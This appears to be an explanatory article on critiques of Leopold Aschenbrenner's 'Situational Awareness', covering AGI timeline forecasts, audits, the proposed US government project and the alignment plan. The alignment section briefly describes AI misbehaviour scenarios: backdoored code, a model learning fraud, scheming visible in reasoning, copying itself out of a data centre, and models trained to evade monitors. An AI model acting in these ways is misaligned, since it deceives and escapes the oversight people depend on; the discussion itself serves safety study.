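# Objections to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and its case for a US government AGI project

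## What the essay argued

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it online in June 2024. By AGI he means AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, and his test is whether a system could do the job of an AI researcher. He forecast AGI by about 2027 and, by 2030, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argued that the US government would have to run the effort to build superintelligence, keep it out of China's hands and use America's lead to make it safe. Critics have objected to nearly every step of this argument. Many of them work on AI safety and agree that superintelligence may be near, but they doubt that anyone can make it safe in the middle of a race, that a lead would make it safer, and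 that every agreement with China would fail.

### The author and his readers

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). He worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and lost that job when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and superalignment is the same problem for systems smarter than the people trying to control them.

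OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He thinks the real reason was an earlier memo in which he called the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. The memo's complaint became one of the essay's main arguments.

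The series spread widely for such a long document. Fortune reported that founders and investors were recommending it to one another and that national security officials were circulating it. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner, a friend, about it for more than four hours in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. But a specialist in AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs and packaged it well. Some safety researchers agreed with most of the predictions and were glad to see them reach a wider public, while others felt he had sold out.

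### The chain of argument

Each essay can stand alone, as Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness*, but together they form one argument with seven links.

1. **AGI arrives by about 2027.** Aschenbrenner calls this "strikingly plausible". He extends the trends that carried OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, counting progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
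2. **An intelligence explosion follows within a year or so.** Once AI systems can do AI research, AI capability rises very fast. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.
3. **Whoever leads gains a decisive advantage.** That is a military lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, cannot resist it. In *The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the government's role, he writes that a lead of months might decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
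4. **The labs cannot keep their secrets.** The secrets are of two kinds: the algorithmic methods, and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whoever copies the weights has the system, so one successful theft by China would wipe out an American lead.
5. **Alignment is unsolved but solvable.** Aschenbrenner expects the first AGIs to do much of the research on aligning their successors. He also thinks that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that failure could be catastrophic.
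6. **No treaty would be stable.** The stakes are too high and the temptation to break out too strong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, took him to have almost no hope in cooperation at all, and disagreed strongly.
7. **Therefore The Project.** This is Aschenbrenner's name for a US government-led AGI effort that merges the leading labs.

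Aschenbrenner argues for The Project, a US government AGI effort, by ruling out the alternatives. If superintelligence is close and will decide wars, somebody has to control it, but he writes that "there are no good options here." In his view, private labs leak secrets, and competition pushes them to hurry. A chief executive with a superintelligence might also be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He thinks regulation suits a slower technology, because managing an intelligence explosion will be more like fighting a war than pushing safety standards through a bureaucracy. Publishing the models openly would give them to China and every rogue state.

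Aschenbrenner argues for The Project by ruling out the alternatives. A critic can therefore accept his whole forecast and still reject his conclusion by showing that he missed an alternative or dismissed one too quickly, or that The Project fails by the standards he applied to the others.

### The design of The Project

Aschenbrenner expects officials in Washington to grow more worried about AI around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration, such as AI helping novices make bioweapons, or after the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. In his scenario, the government AGI project, which he calls The Project, starts between late 2026 and 2028. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, where they accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. By 2028 or 2029, the intelligence explosion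 is in progress.

Aschenbrenner proposes something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of the labs, the big cloud companies and the government that would be formally private but function as a project of the national security state. He does not insist on nationalisation in the ordinary sense, though he allows that it could happen. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the "voluntary" safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In a footnote he points out that private firms help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his scheme would be unusually privatised for a weapon of mass destruction. He also wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, so that Congress is not left uninformed as it was about the Manhattan Project.

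Aschenbrenner proposes two tiers of international cooperation for The Project. In the inner tier, a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He wants to include Britain because of the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea because of their role in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries because of their industry. The outer tier is an offer to all other countries, including dictatorships, and he likens it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that give up their own superintelligence programmes and accept limits on dangerous uses would share in the peaceful benefits, and the coalition would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. He expects the United States to enforce this regime if necessary.

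Aschenbrenner expects private companies to sell superintelligence for civilian uses once the dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

### A forecast or a recommendation

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that once officials understand what superintelligence is, they will not leave it to a San Francisco start-up. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks, then shut the country down and spent more than a tenth of GDP. He admits that the government will probably be late and clumsy, as it was with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got $6,000 for his research, and American officials did not act for months on a 1941 British report that an atomic bomb was coming.

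Critics doubt the disclaimer because the same chapter is full of advice. Situational Awareness has a passage headed "Why The Project is the only way", and Aschenbrenner tells the reader whom to recruit as allies and what to offer the rest of the world. He also bases advice on his prediction. "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better," he writes, because officials will need a couple of years to tighten security and build a working merged lab. That follows only for someone who already prefers The Project to the alternatives, since a person who thought it a disaster could accept the same prediction and spend those years trying to delay or redirect it.

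The essay's predictions about Washington may be more likely to come true if officials there take them seriously. Fortune likened the essay's ambition to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which alerted US officials to the Soviet threat. A former strategist in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which Aschenbrenner had belonged, told Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson, despite his praise, worried that even if Aschenbrenner does not want the United States to accelerate at all costs, "his essay will be used by people who do".

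As a forecast, the claim is less certain than its confident tone suggests. thezvi drew a different lesson from Covid, that the government acted, but well after it was too late, and that a similar delay with AI would mean officials realizing too late that they were no longer in charge. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026. He found substantial support for the technology and infrastructure predictions, but the political ones had mostly not come true or had reversed. However, Aschenbrenner's window for the start of The Project runs to 2028, so the central political prediction has not failed yet.

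### Two readings of the argument

Many readers came away with a simple version of the essay, in which superintelligence is an inevitable race that America might lose and so must do everything it can to win. Mowshowitz set out that version in June 2024 in order to reject it, as part of a long reconstruction of the essay. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft, discussed it with him, and confirmed that he was not making this argument. Its weak point is the unstated assumption that winning the race would not itself end in catastrophe, which neither man considers safe.

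The version Aschenbrenner accepts starts from the fear of a close race, whether between countries or companies. Such a race almost certainly ends badly, because nobody in it can risk stopping to check whether the next system is safe. A rival winning would also be very bad. To avoid a close race, he proposes merging the American labs under the government and locking down their secrets to build a large lead. Part of that lead would serve as a safety margin, giving the United States time to slow down and solve safety problems, and the rest would give it a strong position in negotiations.

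Situational Awareness uses a hypothetical scene to show how a lead over China would give the US time for safety work. The people running The Project see ambiguous results from their alignment tests and wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn from an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. A secure two-year lead would let them delay easily, but the theft has eliminated their lead. This is why Aschenbrenner insists on security. Mowshowitz, who agreed with him on that more than on anything else, added that until the labs fix their security, there is no point in developing better software faster, because the rival gets it too.

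Aschenbrenner values speed only for the slack it creates, which would give the United States time to slow down for safety. A government that built a lead and then refused to use any of it would have missed the purpose. A cruder reading treats speed as good in itself and every month spent on safety as a month lost. Both readings call for many of the same actions at the start, including merging the US labs, building enormous computing clusters and treating China as the opponent. They differ only near the end, when somebody has to decide to slow down. An official could therefore adopt Aschenbrenner's version in 2027 and find in 2029 that they were following the cruder one.

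Mowshowitz did not accept the better version either, because he thought that a path like this one "too frequently dooms humanity". He traced the disagreement to how hard alignment is and whether there are any workable alternatives to the race. He thought that many of his own conclusions would change if he shared Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment, and that Aschenbrenner's conclusions would change greatly if Aschenbrenner were sceptical enough about it.

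### The hedge fund

Alongside the essays, Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, based on the same thesis. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. On Patel's podcast, Aschenbrenner said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, an investor could perhaps make a hundred times their money.

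Aschenbrenner stood to profit if people believed his warning that AGI was a national emergency. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that either Aschenbrenner no longer thought the risk to human survival was a big deal or he was "arguably being disingenuous". Another objection, which does not depend on his motives, is that his large fund supplies capital to the build-out whose dangers he describes. thezvi, who praised his courage and honesty, still worried that the fund might make matters worse.

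The reply is that Aschenbrenner had given up OpenAI equity worth nearly $1 million, which someone who was only after money would be unlikely to do. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to back a sincere conviction with his own savings, and a spokesperson for the firm said that it held almost all of his net worth. Giving up the equity is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote in 2024, but it doesn't answer the complaint about capital, because an investor's sincerity doesn't change how much capital he moves.

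The fund managed more than $1.5 billion in October 2025 and later grew much larger, though estimates of its size vary widely. CNBC put the peak at $45 billion (relayed in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*), while the Financial Times put the fund at more than $20 billion before the summer of 2026 (relayed in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*). In July 2026, its bets on AI stocks, many of them made with borrowed money, did badly. It sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount to repay its lenders. It still manages more than $10 billion, mainly in private investments, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion.

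Aschenbrenner's letter to his investors, dated 24 November 2026, is more than 160 pages long, about the length of the original essay. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. The fund has stopped borrowing for now. In the letter, Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligence in 2028, two years earlier than he did in the essay.

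Neither the gains nor the crash is much of a test of the essay. An investor can be right about AI and still lose badly by investing borrowed money, and can make a lot of money from chips and power stations without having a view on treaties or alignment.

Most critics have disputed particular steps in the essay's argument. The first is the forecast of AGI by 2027, without which there is no emergency. Critics also question whether anyone could solve alignment in the time that forecast leaves, and whether a country with a lead would use it to work on safety. Others doubt that a government project could keep the weights secure, or argue that pursuing a decisive advantage would itself make war more likely. On China, critics dispute whether there was a race in 2024, whether the essay helped to start one, and whether the US and Chinese governments could have reached an agreement instead. Finally,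 they question whether a government should control superintelligence at all.

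## The forecast of AGI by 2027

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner bases his 2027 forecast on the growth of effective compute. He estimates how much it grew in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then projects how much it will grow in the next four. He defines AGI as a system that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, so the forecast can be tested at the end of 2027.

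### Counting the orders of magnitude

The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Better algorithms contributed roughly the same again, since each year researchers could reach a given level of performance with about a third of the compute. The two factors multiply, so the OOMs add:

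0.5 + 0.5 = 1 OOM a year, and so 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, in four years.

Aschenbrenner's best guess is higher than the trend rates imply, at about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times, within a range of 3 to 6. That works out at 1.25 OOMs a year. The extra growth most likely comes from a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which would add nearly 3 OOMs of computing power instead of 2. He calls such a cluster only plausible. The difference matters because he puts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and growth at the trend rates would fall a little short of that over the four years to the end of 2027.

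David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, recalculated the forecast with growth rates from Epoch AI, a research group whose data Aschenbrenner had also used. Epoch had computing power growing 4.1 times a year and algorithms adding another factor of 3, for a combined 12.3 times a year, or 1.09 OOMs. That is slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's round figure of 1, yet davidad got a later date, the second quarter of 2028, probably because Aschenbrenner's line climbs faster than his round figures imply. Covering 5 OOMs takes four years at the line's 1.25 a year and about 4.6 years at 1.09. davidad complained that the dashed part of the line seemed to ignore, or even reverse, a slowdown in the trend.

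He was joking about half a year being important, and his other dates are more informative. He thought the third quarter of 2029 was the most likely time for AGI, and his median was the second quarter of 2031, three years after his own line crossed the threshold. These dates are consistent with his line because an extrapolation gives a date only once someone has decided how many OOMs AGI requires. At about one OOM a year, each OOM of error in that number moves the date by a year.

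The graph also leaves out the third ingredient, which Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". He thinks models have abilities they cannot use because of fixable handicaps, such as having to answer at once, without notes or a calculator. He estimates that on mathematics problems, letting a model reason step by step can help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested GPT-4 on tasks that required it to act on its own. The bare model succeeded at 5% of them, and the same underlying model reached nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software.

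He also thought models could improve a lot by thinking longer. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months, an increase of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Jones had found in 2021, with the board game Hex, that 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace 1 OOM of extra training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of extra training, or three years of progress at the trend rates.

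*Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a newsletter writer's review of the series, found GPT-4.5, a newer base model, underwhelming, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a leap at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It also asked whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump in capability arrived on time entirely through unhobbling. He would surely be right about the date, but it would be odd to credit his straight-line extrapolation, since he could not plot unhobbling on the line.

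### The labels on the axis

Critics disputed the right-hand axis of Aschenbrenner's graph, where GPT-2 corresponds to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, so that extending the line leads to an AI researcher. Few disputed the left-hand axis, which measures effective compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, said the problem was that nobody knows how far up the graph human-level research lies, not whether the line is straight. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out", which is a much weaker claim than reading it off a trend. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, expected the trend to continue but said the right-hand axis was "assuming the conclusion". He thought the GPT models had far more stored knowledge than a high schooler but were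 worse than a preschooler at handling new problems. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pointed out that Aschenbrenner never defines intelligence. GPT-4 was well above a high schooler in some respects and well below in others, and it isn't clear that the average of the two means anything.

With the labels removed, the graph shows that five OOMs turned a model that sometimes wrote a coherent paragraph into one that passed school exams. Another five will presumably produce a much better model. To conclude that this model could do the job of an AI researcher, one has to assume that children and language models develop along the same scale, and that the researcher's job is one equal step beyond the exams. The graph contains no evidence for either assumption.

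Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed" but finds it informative, and he blames most of GPT-4's failings on hobbling. But if handicaps are hiding raw intelligence that is already there, then "smart high schooler" describes a version of GPT-4 without those handicaps, which nobody had yet built, and he can attribute almost any failure of the real model to hobbling.

The objection succeeds as a criticism of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, and would even if AGI arrived by 2027. But it gives no reason to expect AGI later than that. Yudkowsky doesn't know where the threshold is, so it could be nearer than Aschenbrenner thought as well as farther away.

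### The obstacles of 2024

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the national security law outlet Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) gave reasons to expect AGI after 2027. He argued that Aschenbrenner had assumed without proof that several unsolved problems would be solved.

The first was reasoning. Kannegieter argued that language models match patterns rather than learn underlying rules, and that this was why GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits. He also cited ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. This objection has held up worst. Models now work through problems at length and run code when they need to calculate. By the autumn of 2025, as *Retrospective Book Review* noted, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad,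 and Aaronson had credited GPT-5 with a meaningful contribution to a paper on quantum computing. Whether this is "really" reasoning is still debatable, but Kannegieter had cited failures at five-digit sums as evidence that models lacked it.

Kannegieter was also worried about data. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, and much expert knowledge has never been written down. Aschenbrenner had conceded "a very real chance things stall out" for this reason, but guessed that the labs would find a way around it. He cited AlphaGo as a precedent, a Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter replied that Go has a winner and a loser, whereas most tasks offer no clear signal to learn from.

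Both men were partly right. The labs did find their equivalent of self-play for work whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a competition mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71% by rewarding correct answers, without any further training on text. Kannegieter's point still has force for other work, and the most serious current dissent about timelines derives from it.

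Hallucinations, the false but convincing statements that models produce, were the other main obstacle he saw. He predicted that a research system that fabricated results even a small share of the time, and then built on them, would soon be useless. Models still hallucinate, but they have become useful in AI research, probably because researchers can check so much of that work by running the code and seeing whether a change to the training method raises the score.

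### Three audits

In June 2025, a year after publication, Nathan Delisle checked the predictions by turning each trend into a number for the current date. For computing power, he started from GPT-4's estimated training run in March 2023, projected growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, and compared the result with Epoch's estimates for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about a quarter of an OOM below the projection, and xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an OOM above it. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace.

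His estimate for algorithms is less reliable than that verdict suggests. He multiplied the gains from several published techniques, got an overall improvement of 3.5 to 10 times since GPT-4, and converted it to 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. That conversion spreads the gains over 15 months, but 27 months had passed since GPT-4's release. Over 27 months, the same gains come to about 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, below Aschenbrenner's trend. The labs keep their best methods secret, so the true figure may well be higher than the public evidence shows.

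The next two audits relied heavily on AI. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to search the web and assess each claim as of March, and Google's Gemini to criticize the analysis in two rounds. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, relied substantially on Claude for research and drafting, though its writer takes responsibility for the grades.

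| Prediction | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | *A Two-Year Scorecard*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | Roughly on pace | Algorithms ahead of forecast | On track |
| Investment | On pace or slightly ahead | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | At best $60 billion a year, against a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026 | Behind, not formally graded |
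| Capabilities | Outside the audit | Benchmarks met, no "shocking leap" | On track |
| AGI by 2027 | Plausible if bottlenecks ease | Unresolved, more credible than six months before | Open |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it appears, because *A Two-Year Scorecard* takes its verdict on compute from Delisle and part of its case on revenue from Harris. Overall, the scorecard rated three predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong (the claim that open models would fade). The audits are also strongest on what is easiest to count, such as spending and chips. These are inputs, and showing that they arrived on schedule would not persuade a critic who objected to the labels on the axis.

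*A Two-Year Scorecard* is most useful for stating in advance what would change each grade. It will count the AGI forecast as wrong if, by 1 January 2028, no system has demonstrably automated "a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering". This standard is much easier to meet than Aschenbrenner's own, which was a system that could "fully automate my or my friends' job".

### The evidence of November 2026

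A METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, looked at computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

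The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. Even so, the assessment provides evidence about the job in Aschenbrenner's definition, which no graph of computing power could do.

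Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system would pass Aschenbrenner's test. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

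The METR findings were their biggest reason. They worked out that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, and three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then tried several extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gave the second half of 2027. Extending what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 after they discarded the runs that did not fit the new evidence. These dates are close together, but all the methods assume that the recent acceleration will continue, and most rely on data from the same company.

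The group's forecasts also changed considerably during the year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August. A forecast that one piece of evidence can shorten this much could lengthen again, though every revision in 2026 moved the dates earlier.

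Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, read the METR findings similarly in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier pace. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

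Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the main dissent in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with checkable answers. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

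METR's evidence also comes mostly from well-defined tasks, so the two camps disagree less about the facts than about how much of AI research consists of such tasks. Aschenbrenner described the researcher's job as fairly straightforward: read the literature, think of an idea, run the experiment, interpret the result. If he is right, AI that can run and improve experiments is most of the way to automating AI research. But if the hard part is knowing which questions deserve an experiment, the acceleration could continue for some time and then stall short of AGI. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and if expert reviewers accepted one of the resulting papers, that would be strong evidence against their view. For now the AI Futures Project's date looks possible, perhaps likely, but the rejected papers are a good reason not to treat it as settled.

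Kapoor and colleagues also argue that organisations and institutions will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. This matters for how soon AI will transform medicine or the law, but much less for Aschenbrenner's forecast, which requires only that AI labs adopt automated researchers. The labs have a strong incentive to do so quickly.

### Critics who accept the date

The objections that have weakened most since 2024 are that language models could not reason and that the labs would run out of data before AGI. Doubts remain about whether models can do open-ended research. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 was better than his graph justified.

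One argument against The Project depends on when AGI arrives. Kannegieter thought another decade would allow time for technical safety work and for building trust between governments, making measures such as nationalising the labs unnecessary. Nobody can count on that decade if AGI is a year or two away.

Most of the essay's critics on AI safety never relied on the forecast being wrong. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" but added that "an invalid argument is an invalid argument". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought much of the analysis was good, including the case for a rapid rise in investment and capability, but called racing China to AGI "one of the literally worst things someone could try to achieve". Mowshowitz also found the date plausible in 2024, when a prediction market he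 had set up gave a 33% chance of drop-in AI workers by the end of 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that AI systems may be improving themselves within a year, and that such a fast timeline would probably go very badly.

These critics think a shorter timeline makes a race more dangerous because it leaves less time to find out whether the systems are safe. Lifland and colleagues now hold almost exactly the forecast Aschenbrenner published in 2024, but draw the opposite conclusion. They want an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by the time they build one.

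## Whether alignment can be solved in time

Aschenbrenner thought the labs could probably align superintelligence in time, though he found the prospect terrifying. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he proposed that people first align AI systems somewhat smarter than themselves, using methods developed from today's. Those systems would then work out how to align successors that no human could understand. In 2024 critics could mostly only argue about whether this would work, but researchers now have models good enough to try parts of it.

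### Where human feedback runs out

Labs steer their models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that has written a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so the lab wouldn't know what to reward or penalise. He thought the problem was already starting to show, since labs had gone from paying casual online workers a few dollars for labelling to paying experts about $100 an hour for hard science questions.

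Aschenbrenner wants to instil fairly modest rules, which he calls side constraints: don't lie, don't break the law, don't copy yourself out of the data centre. His example is a model that learns by trial and error to run a business and make money. Fraud sometimes makes money, so training will reinforce it unless somebody notices and penalises it, and nobody can notice once the model's dealings are too complicated to follow. He treats the choice of values as a separate question, because labs don't yet know how to reliably give a superintelligence even very basic values.

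### The plan in two stages

Aschenbrenner expects even the first automated AI researchers to be superhuman at some things. He expects their abilities to be uneven, so by the time a system matches people at its weakest part of research, it will be far better than they are at coding or mathematics. He compares supervising such a system to a smart high schooler supervising someone with a PhD. He thinks several methods together could make this supervision work, although none would be enough alone.

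Aschenbrenner points out that judging work is easier than doing it. He needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. Teams of experts could therefore reject a lot of misbehaviour by a system slightly smarter than they are. He doesn't expect this to work for much smarter systems, since GPT-3 could not have reliably caught a malicious GPT-4.

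AI assistants can help the experts check work they couldn't check alone, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. Someone who would never find a bug in a million lines of code can check line 394,894 once an assistant has flagged it. Aschenbrenner expects this to help a lot when the difficulty is the amount of work. He is less hopeful when the person checking the work can't understand the ideas, as someone who knew only Newtonian physics couldn't understand quantum physics.

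Aschenbrenner relies on generalisation for work that nobody can check. Labs would train a model to be honest on questions that people understand and hope that it stays honest on the rest. This has some precedent in models trained on ratings of English answers, which tend to behave well in French too. He also argues that a superhuman system presumably knows when it is breaking the law, so trainers only have to draw out a concept it already has. He researched generalisation of this kind at OpenAI and admits that he may be biased towards it.

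Researchers can also try to examine a model's internal activity and its written reasoning. Aschenbrenner regards fully reverse-engineering a large neural network as a moonshot, but has more hope for a "lie detector" that picks out the internal activity associated with lying. He also thinks the first AGIs will probably reason in English before they answer, so people could read the reasoning and catch any scheming. He calls work on keeping that reasoning readable and truthful "criminally underrated".

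If all this succeeds, millions of trusted automated researchers would work on aligning the next generation. Aschenbrenner sees no way for people to align a true superintelligence directly. By the end of the intelligence explosion, the systems would have unfamiliar designs and would almost certainly no longer reason in English. He wants labs to be willing to spend a large fraction of their computing power on automated alignment research, and to demand extremely high confidence before each further tenfold increase in effective compute. In case alignment fails anyway, he proposes layers of defence, including data centres with no internet connection, AI monitors, and a ban on training models against the monitoring tools, because such training would teach the models to evade them.

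Aschenbrenner raised many of the critics' objections himself in the chapter. In a footnote he called muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan" but added that it might be the only one available. He thought that perhaps a few dozen serious researchers were working on the problem, and that no lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He was still optimistic, because the field was full of easy research nobody had done and deep learning had turned out more benign than some had feared ten years earlier. He gave the methods for somewhat-superhuman systems "a pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working. He worried most about the intelligence explosion he expected to follow.

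### A small model teaching a large one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which Aschenbrenner co-authored, reports the experiment behind the bet on generalisation. Because nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence, the team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superintelligence.

They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with plenty of mistakes. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

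PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. If the large model scores only 60% when trained on the teacher's answers, its PGR is 0. If it scores 70%, its PGR is 0.5, and if it scores 80%, its PGR is 1, meaning the teacher's mistakes didn't lower its score.

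The students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. The team then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

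Results were worse on the other two kinds of task. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, although it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a central step in RLHF. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. It is also the closest of the three to what labs do when they align a model.

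Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same structure, with each generation helping to align the next. The chain clearly improved the chess results, but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

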